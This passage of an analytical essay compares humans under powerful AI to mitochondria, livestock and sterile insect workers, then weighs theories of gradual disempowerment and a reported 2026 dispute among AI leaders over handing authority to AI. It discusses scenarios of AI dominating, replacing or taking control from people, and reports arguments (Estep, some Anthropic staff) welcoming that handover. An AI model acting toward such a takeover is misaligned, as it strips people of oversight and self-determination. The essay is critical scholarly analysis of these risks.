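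In all of these cases, people would be breeders for as long as they controlled AI reproduction, and competitors if they lost that control, but they would not be parts. The HUN-REN Centre warns in its announcement that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually take some that people need. Szathmáry says that AI might "replace or at least dominate humans". People could then lose freedom and get nothing in return, whereas a cell that gives up its independence gains the protection of a body.

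Robin and colleagues think people's growing reliance on technology could be the start of a partnership in which neither side can reproduce alone. At present machines depend on people to build and power them, so both sides gain. But Robin and colleagues doubt that machines that could sustain and copy themselves would have a reason to cooperate with living things.

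## Are mitochondria, farm animals or sterile workers good models for humans under AI?

A mitochondrion depends on its cell, a dairy cow on its farmer and a worker ant on its colony, and none of them directs what it depends on. Writers have used all three as models for the future of people living with powerful machines. The models suggest quite different futures, because cows can reproduce and most worker ants cannot, and because a farmer can do without cows more easily than a cell can do without mitochondria.

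### Mitochondria

The bacterial ancestor of mitochondria had settled inside another cell by about 1.8 billion years ago. Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues (2024), in *Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, infer that this bacterium had thousands of protein-coding genes. More than 99 per cent of its genes have since disappeared or moved to the host cell's nucleus, and the mitochondria of living species keep between 1 and 67 protein-coding genes. Human mitochondria have 37 genes. Thirteen code for proteins, as in mammals generally (*Mitonuclear Interactions in the Maintenance of Mitochondrial Integrity*), and the other 24 make RNA that helps build those proteins.

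A mitochondrial gene starts its move when a copy of it gets into the nucleus. If the nuclear copy works and its protein can get back into the mitochondrion, mutations can destroy the original without harming the cell. The move can save energy, because a cell has many copies of the mitochondrial genome but usually only one nuclear genome. With 1,000 mitochondrial copies, for instance, a gene 1,000 DNA letters long takes up a million letters in the mitochondria and only 1,000 in the nucleus.

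Even so, Butenko and colleagues think that a gene newly moved to the nucleus is usually slightly harmful at first and becomes established mostly by luck, in small populations. Genes rarely move back, so mitochondria could lose most of their genes even if few of the moves brought an immediate advantage. The losses seem to have come in bursts, and most major lineages have changed little in the past billion years.

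In most species, including humans, only the mother passes on mitochondria. This limits contests between strains, but mitochondria and the rest of the cell can still have different interests. According to *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging*, some mitochondrial mutations in flowering plants block pollen production. Suppose a normal plant has 10 offspring from its seeds and fathers another 10 with its pollen, while a plant with such a mutation makes no pollen and puts the resources it saves into 12 seeds. Each offspring gets half of a parent's nuclear genes, so the normal plant passes on 10 copies of a typical nuclear gene and the mutant passes on 6. Mitochondria travel only in seeds, so the mutation raises the number of offspring that inherit them from 10 to 12. *Inheritance through the cytoplasm* explains that mutations that harm only males should build up in animals for the same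 reason, though the evidence from animals is mixed.

Writers disagree about whether people or machines correspond to the mitochondria. In Ultraphyte's *Mitochondrial Singularity* (2013), the microbiologist and novelist Joan Slonczewski compares mitochondria, which "outsource their genes to the nucleus", to people, who have handed over memory to writing and computers, and chess to machines. Slonczewski reports that about 1,500 genes from the bacterium that became the mitochondrion still work from the nucleus. That figure is probably too high, because mitochondrial proteins have mixed evolutionary origins, as Oborník acknowledges in *In the beginning was the word* (2019).

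In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey gives the mitochondrion's role to AI rather than to humans. He suggests that if children were to inherit their parents' AI, inheritance from one parent would probably work best, as it does for mitochondria. The Node, a website for developmental biologists, has published a similar proposal that AI might be a "new cognitive organelle" that would power human thought without replacing it.

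As the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology describes it, Rainey's later proposal with Hochberg mixes the roles, because people would supply both energy, as mitochondria do, and reproduction. People's bodies would be a poor source of energy, because all of it comes from food, which a machine could burn instead. People would have to supply energy by building and running power stations, and machines might learn to do that work.

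Inheritance from one parent would also create the conflict of interest seen in mitochondria. If only mothers passed on their AI, a system that helped daughters but harmed sons could spread, because sons would not pass on their copies anyway.

Slonczewski's version works best for skills. Someone who always follows a navigation app may become unable to manage without it, just as a mitochondrion can't work without proteins from the rest of the cell. But a mitochondrion can't rebuild a gene it has lost, whereas children whose parents never memorised a phone number are born with the same capacity for memory as their great-grandparents. They could learn to use it if phones disappeared. The loss would be closer to the mitochondrial one if machines held knowledge that people needed to survive and nobody left could teach it. That could happen within a generation or two, without any change in human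 genes.

Mitochondria may have begun as a kind of livestock. *Breath-giving cooperation* mentions Szathmáry's suggestion of "internal farming", in which the host swallowed bacteria but did not digest them all. *Can a Symbiont (Also) Be Food?* cites theoretical models in which the partnership starts this way. Other researchers think the ancestor of mitochondria was a parasite that invaded the host.

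### Farm animals

Oborník compares the two processes. People hunted wild animals before they discovered that a few species could live close to them without stress, and humans and those species then came to depend on each other. Sheep, goats and cattle have lived under human control for roughly 10,000 years, and their numbers have grown enormously. In *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues estimate that domesticated mammals, mostly livestock, weigh about 630 million tonnes. That is about ten times as much as all wild mammals, which weigh about 20 million tonnes on land and 40 million at sea.

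Selective breeding has changed farm animals' bodies. Zuidhof, Schneider and colleagues (2014) raised a modern strain of meat chicken on the same feed as two strains that breeders had left unselected since 1957 and 1978. At eight weeks the 1957 birds weighed 0.9 kilograms on average, the 1978 birds 1.8 and the modern birds 4.2. Such fast growth can harm the birds. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports that in British flocks at about 40 days old, more than a quarter of the birds walked poorly and about 3 per cent could hardly walk.

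Farmers also restrict what the animals can do. Many farms keep pregnant sows in crates about 60 centimetres wide, too narrow to turn round in. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, estimated from the 2017 US agricultural census that about 99 per cent of the country's farmed animals lived on factory farms.

John Stewart uses farming to explain how controlling others for selfish reasons can also benefit them. In Heylighen's summary, a farmer looks after crops in order to eat more of them, but spacing them evenly, weeding and pruning also free them from destructive competition for light, water and nutrients. Orchard trees, for example, don't have to outgrow one another as forest trees do. The crops grow and reproduce better, so management increases the fitness of both the farmer and the crops. A shepherd does the same for sheep by protecting them from wolves and leading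 them to pasture.

Higher fitness doesn't necessarily mean a longer or more pleasant life. Suppose a wild flock loses 40 adults a year and raises 40 lambs. Under a shepherd's care, 120 lambs survive, and the shepherd eats 70 of them. The other 50 outnumber the 40 adults that die, so the flock grows by 10 a year even though the shepherd kills most of the lambs. Stewart's argument explains why sheep are common, but it is little help in judging whether a sheep is better off with a shepherd.

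Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, drew the more hopeful conclusion in 1863. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he predicted that machines would come to rule the Earth and that people would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off domesticated than in their present wild state, because people on the whole treat their animals kindly and machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. The letter is partly satire, and Butler ends it by calling for the destruction of every machine.

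Industrial farming, which developed after Butler wrote, is a serious problem for his argument. Chicken farmers need chickens, but a bird that can hardly walk may still be profitable. Owners who need animals keep the population going and preserve the traits they use, but they protect each animal's comfort only as far as discomfort reduces what they get from it, or they care about its comfort for other reasons.

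Domesticating people would also be slow. The 48 years between the oldest and newest chicken strains cover dozens of chicken generations but fewer than two human ones, at 28 years each. To breed people, a machine would have to influence who had children over several centuries. Taming is faster, but its effects are not inherited. People in Asia have caught and trained wild elephants for thousands of years, mostly without selective breeding, and calves born in the wild are still untamed. An AI system could similarly shape people's habits through rewards and convenience within a few years, but their children would not be born any more docile.

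Farm animals also had no say in how farming developed, whereas people design AI systems, own them and can pass laws about them. Boudry's reverse comparison in Quillette, which treats AI as the domesticated party, fits better as long as developers decide which systems to copy.

The number of mitochondria in a body doesn't settle which partner is in control. Oborník estimates that a human body contains at least 3 × 10¹⁵ of them, about 100 per cell. He writes that from the bacterial point of view people are just "very sophisticated motile incubators", and he asks which partner has been domesticated. Likewise, billions of copies of an AI system could mean that people were using it heavily or that it was good at spreading through them.

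### Sterile workers

Natural selection can produce sterile worker ants, even though they have no offspring to inherit their sterility, because genes can have different effects in different individuals. In honeybees, for example, most female larvae could become either queens or workers, depending mainly on what the workers feed them. A gene that makes poorly fed females into good helpers can therefore pass to the next generation through their well-fed sisters. The worker's own copy is lost when she dies, but her work helps relatives that carry other copies. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours her sterility if the extra relatives she raises make up for the offspring she gives up.

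Termites evolved worker castes without the unusual genetics of ants and bees. Termites of both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, and their workers can be male or female. A colony usually starts with a king and queen that stay together, and other helper castes also evolved in monogamous families like this. In some species a worker can still develop into a reproductive adult, while in others it remains a worker for life.

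Boomsma's theory says a major transition requires helpers that are committed for life and a closed group, which Bourke explains is one that no new genes enter after the founding pair. Boomsma puts societies whose members can mate with outsiders in a separate category that doesn't lead to major transitions. By that standard, human societies are not on the way to having castes, because people constantly marry outsiders.

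Even in closed groups, relatives' interests can conflict. Policing among workers limits this conflict, and Bourke suggests that it helped some species evolve larger differences between queens and workers. Workers' inability to recognise their closest kin can also limit conflict. When a queen has mated with several males, a worker would pass on more of her genes by favouring full sisters over half-sisters when rearing new queens, but workers can't reliably tell them apart.

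In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey considers whether people could form such colonies with one another, with a single lineage having all the children and everyone else working to support it. He thinks this is almost impossible, and writes that it would be "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people today. The workers' genes would at least reach the next generation, because the children they raised would be their relatives.

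People who served an AI system would have no such route. An AI has no genes, so a person's relatedness to it is zero. If someone gave up having two children so that a company could run a million more copies of a model, the benefit in Hamilton's rule, weighted by relatedness, would still be zero. The model may have learned from that person's writing, and its copies may spread the person's ideas, but neither would replace the genes the children would have carried. The result would change only if the AI used its resources to help the person's relatives have more children.

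Policing would not fix this. When a honeybee worker's sisters destroy her eggs, she still has many relatives among the queen's young. If a machine prevented people from having children, they would have no compensating genetic benefit, and natural selection would favour anyone who evaded the restriction. Selection would act slowly, however, and an institution can last without breeding its own members. Monasteries have survived for centuries by recruiting celibate monks from outside. An AI system that relied on childless workers could do the same as long as other people kept having children.

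The aphids that ants keep are a closer model for people under AI than sterile workers are. Heylighen and Campbell mention these aphid "cows" as an example of cooperation between unrelated species. The ants drive off predators and drink the sugary liquid the aphids release. Unlike sterile workers, the aphids have young of their own. Some ants also eat the aphids they protect. A controller unrelated to those it controls has reason to look after them only while they provide something.

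Sterile workers are a better model for groups of AI agents than for people. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) draws on the major transitions, including insect colonies, for ways to make selfish agents cooperate. It describes how a global agent could set incentives for a group of selfish learners, much as one of Stewart's managers would. Agents that run copies of the same model also resemble the cells of a body, because they start with the same stored information. If one agent shuts down so that another can finish the job, the model loses nothing it could have passed on. But the likeness is incomplete while developers do the copying, because an agent's help to its group need not affect how many copies are made later.

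### What if the controller no longer needs them?

The table compares the three cases with people who rely heavily on AI today.

| Part | Does it still reproduce? | Can it leave? | Does it share the whole's reproductive fate? | Does the controller need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion | Yes, inside the cell | No | Mostly, but only through the mother's line | Almost always |
| Farm animal | Breeding stock does, under the farmer's control; most meat animals die first | Sometimes, as feral goats and pigs have | No, because farmers have their own children | Only while it is worth its keep |
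| Sterile worker | No, or only by laying eggs that become males | Hardly ever | Yes, through the queen's offspring | The colony needs workers but can lose individuals |
| Person who relies on AI | Yes | Usually, at some cost | No | AI needs people to build, power and repair it, but perhaps not permanently |

The last column matters most for people because they lack the protection that sterile workers have. A colony cannot survive without its workers, and its success also spreads their genes. If an AI system controlled people and could reproduce without them, its success would not be tied to theirs in this way. Their place would depend on what they contributed or on whether the system's goals included their welfare.

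Horses are the best-known example of a working animal that machines replaced. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. They could still pull ploughs as well as before, but tractors, lorries and cars took over most of their work, and by 1960 about 3 million were left. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its importance in the same way.

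Even mitochondria can be replaced, though this seems to be extremely rare. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) describes *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism with a nucleus but no mitochondria. It lives in animal guts, where there is little oxygen. Many microbes in such places have mitochondria that no longer use oxygen to release energy, and in some microbes the mitochondria supply no energy at all. The cells usually keep their mitochondria because these assemble iron-sulphur clusters, small components that some essential proteins need.

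The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes for another way of making iron-sulfur clusters, which works in the main part of the cell. This allowed the lineage to lose its mitochondria altogether. But a cell may still need its mitochondria for something else. The human parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* has kept remnants of its mitochondria that provide no energy and probably make no clusters, apparently because they produce compounds it needs to form protective cysts.

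Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, also found no trace of mitochondria in two relatives of *Monocercomonoides*. They infer that the loss happened about 100 million years ago, so cells without mitochondria can last. But biologists have found no other such loss among the descendants of the first cell with mitochondria. A part that does many jobs is hard to replace completely, which is some reason to expect people to remain useful for longer than a list of the tasks AI can already do would suggest. It isn't a strong reason, because engineers can deliberately look for a substitute for each job, whereas these cells had to acquire the right genes by chance.

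People could also be replaced while they still produced more than they consumed. Suppose that supporting one person takes 60 units of resources a day and that the person's work produces 100, while a machine uses 20 to produce 100. A controller with plenty of spare resources would gain by keeping the person as well as the machines, since the person still adds 40. If resources were scarce, the 60 units could instead run three machines that produced 300, and a controller that cared only about output would gain by switching. The outcome depends partly on how many resources the machines need and whether people compete with them for the same land and energy.

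Butler believed that the reproduction of machines would "remain always in our hands", so they would always need people. Without that assumption, his argument that they would treat us kindly depends entirely on their goals. Horses in the United States have recovered to about 7 million, according to a 2017 survey for the American Horse Council, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. A controller might likewise value people for reasons other than their work, but it would then decide how many to keep and what their lives were like.

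## Do these theories treat the loss of autonomy as harmless?

Few writers who compare the human future with earlier transitions call the loss of autonomy harmless. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not evaluate it in 1995. Turchin and Joslyn considered it a danger that people could avoid. The most favourable account is *Metaman* (1993), in which the writer Gregory Stock describes humanity and its machines as one superorganism. The economist Lisi Krall thinks that people became parts of such a system when they took up farming, and that the system now threatens them.

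| Author | What happens to the parts | Is it harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, 1995 | Units lose the ability to replicate alone | No judgement |
| Turchin and Joslyn, 1989 | Some people merge into larger beings | Only if it suppresses their creative freedom |
| Stock, 1993 | People live inside a global superorganism | No |
| Heylighen, 2000 | People depend on one another more | No, most people gain freedom |
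| Hochberg, 2025 | People and AI come to depend on each other | Not necessarily |
| Krall, 2023 | Farming ties people to an expanding economy | Yes |
| Szathmáry, 2026 | Evolvable AI replaces or dominates people | Yes |

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not need to evaluate the loss of autonomy, because a biologist can explain why worker ants became sterile without deciding whether sterility was bad for the ants. Carmel and colleagues take the same approach to people. They write that society may become a higher level that "may dominate the individual humans within it", and treat this as a hypothesis to investigate.

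Szathmáry's 2026 warning does not contradict his earlier work. It concerns AI that competes with people, whereas the 1995 theory mostly concerns units that join together. The warning also depends on the value judgement that human survival and freedom matter, which no theory of transitions can supply.

### Could people keep free will as cells keep their functions?

In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin complained that modern nations increasingly define people's needs, tastes and opinions for them. He thought that pure individualism left life without a higher meaning and provoked totalitarianism. In his view, totalitarianism met a real need for unity but destroyed the individual creativity that a society needs to develop.

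He and Joslyn returned to the problem in their 1989 Manifesto for Principia Cybernetica, where they call the contradiction between integration and freedom "real, but not insoluble". Their argument has four steps:

1. Humanity has to integrate further, because whatever stops developing perishes.
2. Individual creative freedom drives human evolution, so integration that suppresses it also leads to a dead end.
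3. Cells that joined to form bodies kept their biological functions, "metabolism and fission" (fission here means cell division), and the life of the body arises through these functions.
4. The creative act of free will is the equivalent function in a person, so a larger being can and must preserve it.

The third step is only half true. Living cells in a body still have a metabolism, but many no longer divide. Most of the cells in a human body, by number, are red blood cells, which have no nucleus and cannot divide. Most mature nerve cells never divide either. The body also kills cells for its own benefit. An embryo's fingers separate because the cells between them die, and the immune system destroys most of its developing T cells, including many that would attack the body.

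Normally, cells that can still divide wait for signals from the rest of the body before dividing, and those that ignore the signals may cause cancer. Prosocial World (2019) describes people's destructive behaviour towards the global common good as the social equivalent of cancer.

The comparison therefore undermines the conclusion. Cell division is one of the functions that bodies control most strictly, so if free will corresponds to it, most people would lose their free will, some would keep it for use on request, and the larger being would treat anyone who used it without permission as a disease. Metabolism is a safer comparison, but it resembles eating and breathing more than free choice. Turchin's own theory also predicts that units specialise after they join and lose abilities they no longer use.

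The best reply is that Turchin and Joslyn require a super-being to preserve free will "as an inviolable foundation" and require that people join it freely, which cells never did. A super-being that treated people as a body treats its cells would fail this condition, as a totalitarian state does. In 1977, Turchin had also called his answer the optimistic one and admitted that human beings might be unsuitable material for integration. On this reading, the comparison with cells only illustrates what successful integration might look like.

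This is probably the fairer reading, but it leaves the argument with very little evidence. Turchin and Joslyn can consistently say that good integration preserves freedom. They still need a reason to think such integration is possible, and cells were their main example.

### Would a superorganism need free people?

Turchin and Joslyn's second argument, which does not depend on cells, is that if a larger being needs new ideas and people are the source of them, suppressing people's creativity would harm the larger being too. Heylighen develops this idea in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The superorganism* (2000), where he answers the objection that a social superorganism would be totalitarian.

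Heylighen argues that a global superorganism should encourage people to make their own decisions and try different strategies. He relies on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which is roughly that a system can cope with many kinds of disturbance only if it has enough different responses. If all the ants in a colony follow the same trail, they will miss food that lies elsewhere, so the colony does better when some of them stray. Heylighen adds that the Soviet economy was nothing like an organism, because its planners issued commands with little feedback about the results.

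He also thinks integration mainly restricts the powerful. When organisations depend on one another, it is harder for any one of them to dominate, while specialisation gives ordinary people a wider choice of education and work. A related article, *The Global Superorganism*, likewise predicts increasing freedom and diversity.

This is a good argument against rigid central planning, but it gives people only limited protection. A system may need variety in how people pursue a goal but still not let them choose the goal. A delivery company, for example, can let drivers choose their own routes while it decides where every parcel goes. The argument also depends on the variety coming from people. If a superorganism could get most of its new ideas from AI systems, people's freedom would need some other protection.

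In *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen writes that people are much more independent than ants or the cells of a body, and that society may be more like a slime mould or a sponge, whose cells can also live on their own. This more modest comparison describes present society better than the one in the Manifesto does. But even joining a slime mould is not harmless for every cell. In the best-studied species, about a fifth of the amoebae die to form a stalk that lifts the others up as spores.

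### Comfort inside Metaman

Stock has a different reason for optimism. He writes that living inside the superorganism, which he calls Metaman, "does not enslave or diminish us as individuals", because it shelters people and brings them food and water. According to Kirkus Reviews' review of *Metaman*, he places it after three earlier steps, in which chemicals formed bacteria, bacteria formed animal cells, and those cells formed multicellular organisms. Like Heylighen, Stock compares the superorganism's transport and communications to blood vessels and nerves, and he suggests that space colonies may one day be its offspring.

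His claim that people lose nothing is hard to reconcile with the rest of his book. Kirkus Reviews reports that he wants individual privacy to give way to Metaman's need for data. Someone with food and shelter but no privacy may be comfortable, but is less free than someone with all three. Publishers Weekly's review, *Metaman* (1993), calls the book "supremely optimistic" and finds that it makes no convincing case that Metaman is more than a metaphor.

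In *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, a review from the same year, the roboticist Hans Moravec accepts Stock's picture of Metaman and is enthusiastic about it, but he does not expect Metaman to go on needing people. He thinks Stock overstates the long-term importance of human beings, whom automation was already pushing out of productive work. In his view, they could hope for "a comfortable retirement" or for help in rebuilding themselves as something more useful.

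Moravec also criticises Stock for ignoring the danger of relying on a single Metaman. He would have more confidence in Metaman if there were several, on different planets or around different stars. The same objection applies to Stewart's plan for a single global organisation.

### Success is not the same as welfare

Stock infers from people's material gains that they have lost nothing important. Popular accounts of evolution often make a weaker inference, that a part must be doing well if it has become numerous. But a shepherd's flock can grow even though the shepherd kills most of its lambs. The growth of the human population since farming began shows that the inference is just as unreliable for people.

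In *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, Krall puts the world population at the start of grain farming at 6–10 million. It is now more than 8 billion, about a thousandfold increase in 10,000 years, or roughly 360 generations of 28 years. To produce this growth, couples needed to average only 2.04 surviving children, instead of the 2 that would keep the population steady. Growth of 2 per cent per generation could come with better lives, but also with more hunger, harder work or less freedom, so we can infer very little from the increase about how farming populations lived.

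Krall thinks people lost a great deal of autonomy when they took up farming. On her account, hunter-gatherers each knew how to fend for themselves, and their need to keep moving held their numbers down. Farmers could store grain, and because harvests were uncertain they tried to produce more than they needed. The surplus supported more people and more kinds of specialist, who in turn helped expand production. Individuals came to depend on the collective enterprise for their survival, and Krall argues that this interdependence "reduces if not eliminates individual autonomy".

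Krall's best evidence that this happens whatever the farmers intend comes from ants and termites that grow fungus. They have nothing like human culture, but they too developed large populations and a complex division of labour around their crop. Krall does not claim that people have become a superorganism in the biological sense. She regards global capitalism as a later form of the same expanding system, and she doubts that people can control it because they have struggled to stop climate change and the extinction of other species.

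Krall and Heylighen can both be right, despite seeming to contradict each other, because they measure freedom differently. Heylighen considers how many options a person has within the system, such as jobs and places to live, while Krall considers whether the person could live without it. A software engineer in a large city has far more options than a forager had but is far less able to survive alone. Like Carmel, though, Krall probably exaggerates how self-reliant foragers were.

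People can be content without being free. Turchin feared that they might fall into a society that was perfectly stable and, to its members, perfectly happy, as in the novels of Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley. People's desires could already be manipulated in his time, and he expected this to become easier as scientists learned more about the brain. If a system can change what people want, their satisfaction is weak evidence that it serves them.

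### A transition can happen without being good

The fact that a transition happened, or that it produced something complex, does not show that it was good. Moravec comes close to assuming that it does when he writes that many of the biological and cultural losses that upset people become "merely the birth pangs of something much grander". He expects perhaps a third of species and a larger share of human languages to disappear, but thinks machines and engineered organisms will bring greater diversity in their place. Even if he is right, new machines would not compensate the last speakers of a dying language for its loss.

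Turchin himself explained the flaw in this inference. In *Science and human values*, a 1991 essay on the Principia Cybernetica Web, he repeats a remark that nobody can learn from a railway timetable where they want to go. Science describes how things are, but, he writes, "Goals can be logically derived only from goals, not from knowledge." Nobody is therefore obliged to help evolution produce another level of control just because it has produced them before.

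Turchin tried to bridge the gap by appealing to the human wish for immortality. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, he argues that whatever conflicts with the general course of evolution eventually disappears, so people who want something of themselves to last should contribute to that course. The argument has the right logical form because it starts from a goal, but it persuades only those who share that goal, as he accepts. The premise about evolution is also doubtful, because bacteria have lasted for billions of years without forming bodies.

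The Manifesto goes further and says that each person must act so as to "maximize the potential for continued integration and evolution". That makes integration a duty for everyone, including people who would rather live shorter, unmerged lives. Turchin's own essay shows why the history of life cannot justify such a duty.

Hochberg, who wrote with Rainey about merging humans and AI, is more careful. In the announcement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, he says such a merger would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable organisation. He does not say the merger would be good for people. According to the announcement, he and Rainey also warn that AI evolving by natural selection could become uncontrollable.

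Stability is a benefit to the whole, however, and it may exist because the parts cannot leave. The historical record is also biased, because biologists mostly study wholes that lasted. Suppose 1,000 groups of cells begin to integrate, 980 collapse and kill their members, and the other 20 become stable bodies with many descendants. A biologist who could observe only those descendants would find that integration had led to stability every time, when it had done so in 2 per cent of cases. The word "major" adds to the bias, since Szathmáry reserves it for transitions that produced a vast range of species.

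Because of survivorship bias, the success of past transitions is weak evidence about the chances of the next one. The bias does not show that transitions are usually disastrous, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. When earlier attempts failed, many other lineages survived, but if a single global system failed, there would be no others left.

A whole that exists today may not last. Krall writes that the farming economy has been extremely successful in terms of fitness but may make long-term collapse certain, because "evolution does not see ahead".

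### Losing control without a merger

People could lose control of their societies without merging with AI or becoming a new kind of individual. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work, so they cannot neglect people's needs for long without breaking down.

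AI could weaken both. For over a century, workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Firms and governments that kept people in charge would lose ground to those that did not, and the companies that benefited could use their money to influence the rules.

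Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet even their basic needs. In relative disempowerment, they may be richer than before but have lost most of their influence. Suppose people direct all of an economy's 100 units of spending. The economy then grows to 1,000 units, of which people direct 200 and AI systems 800. People can buy twice as much, but they now direct only 20 per cent of the spending. Stock would point to the doubled spending as evidence that people had lost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues consider even this outcome an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources towards its own ends.

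One objection is that democracies already look after many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners, which shows that people can have influence without working. So far, though, the states that support them have relied on the work of other people, so the evidence does not cover the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Another criticism is that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. If progress stalled while people still did much of the necessary work, they would keep more of their influence.

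Preston Estep describes a similar process with more approval in *Instrumental succession* (2026). He observes that AI companies already protect their models from attack and copying, improve them, and acquire money and computers for them, all things that many theorists expected a dangerous AI to do for itself. Estep expects control to pass to AI as it takes over more of this work. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that the company adopted before February 2025, but more than 80 per cent by May 2026. The engineers who remained involved mostly directed and reviewed the work.

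Estep compares the loss of autonomy to a self-driving car that also has controls for a human driver. At first the human does all the driving and the system learns by observing, but eventually the human controls stop working. He says that agency passes to AI "not as a defection, but as an inheritance", and compares the process to parents and their growing children.

The comparison with a family makes the change sound more natural than it is. Children usually take over as their parents age, whereas people who handed control to AI might have to live under it for generations. Estep argues that language models are already an early merger of humans and machines, because they learned from human writing. But an AI that resembles humans could still ignore their wishes, as a son can ignore his father's.

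Estep takes the risk of extinction from this process seriously. He recommends that people merge further with AI as a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance. He also suggests that merging the major AI systems into one global system might end the competition between them. That would bring back Moravec's worry, because everything would depend on a single system.

It is also unclear whether people would be choosing to lose autonomy. Turchin and Joslyn insisted that integration "can only be free". Estep describes people delegating willingly but hardly noticing the overall change, and Kulveit and colleagues describe those who refuse as being at a disadvantage. People could therefore take each step voluntarily without agreeing to the result.

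### The argument among AI companies

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies publicly argued about this. Madison Mills reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue from examples such as self-driving cars that insisting on human control may be irrational or even unethical if the evidence shows that a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do.

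Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but should stay in charge in many cases even if AI would decide better. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk has long expected people to become "like pet Labradors", much as Samuel Butler did in 1863, though Musk also supports technology to extend the human brain.

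*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei replied the same day and called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He argued that even if an autocracy made decisions more efficiently, this would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

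Amodei treats the loss of autonomy in government as a harm in itself, whatever people might gain from it. Most theories of transitions are less clear on this. His distinction between governing and completing tasks is also useful, because a passenger in a self-driving car can still choose the destination.

The distinction is harder to apply when there are many tasks. Suppose a welfare office asks an AI system to assess 1,000 claims, and officials accept 995 of its recommendations. Each assessment is a task, but together they largely determine who gets help. Mills also mentions a 2024 essay in which Amodei suggested, as one possibility, an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. That would be much closer to governing than driving a car is.

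A second report that day, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quoted his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Castro suggests that the leaders may disagree less in practice than their language implies, since they all build systems that automate more work and all say people should stay in control. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, good intentions will not be enough, because competition would push each of these companies and their customers to delegate more to AI.

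People could also lose control because they no longer understood what they were supposed to control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Officials in the welfare office might keep the right to reject any recommendation but not know when to use it.

Turchin proposed a safeguard that applies to both mergers and delegation. He wanted guarantees that no control structure would ever be the highest "finally and irreversibly", and he advised people facing an unknown future to keep as many alternatives open as possible. By that standard, whether people can take decisions back matters more than how many they hand over. In Estep's comparison, a passenger who can still drive could take over from the machine until the last stage, when the steering wheel no longer works.
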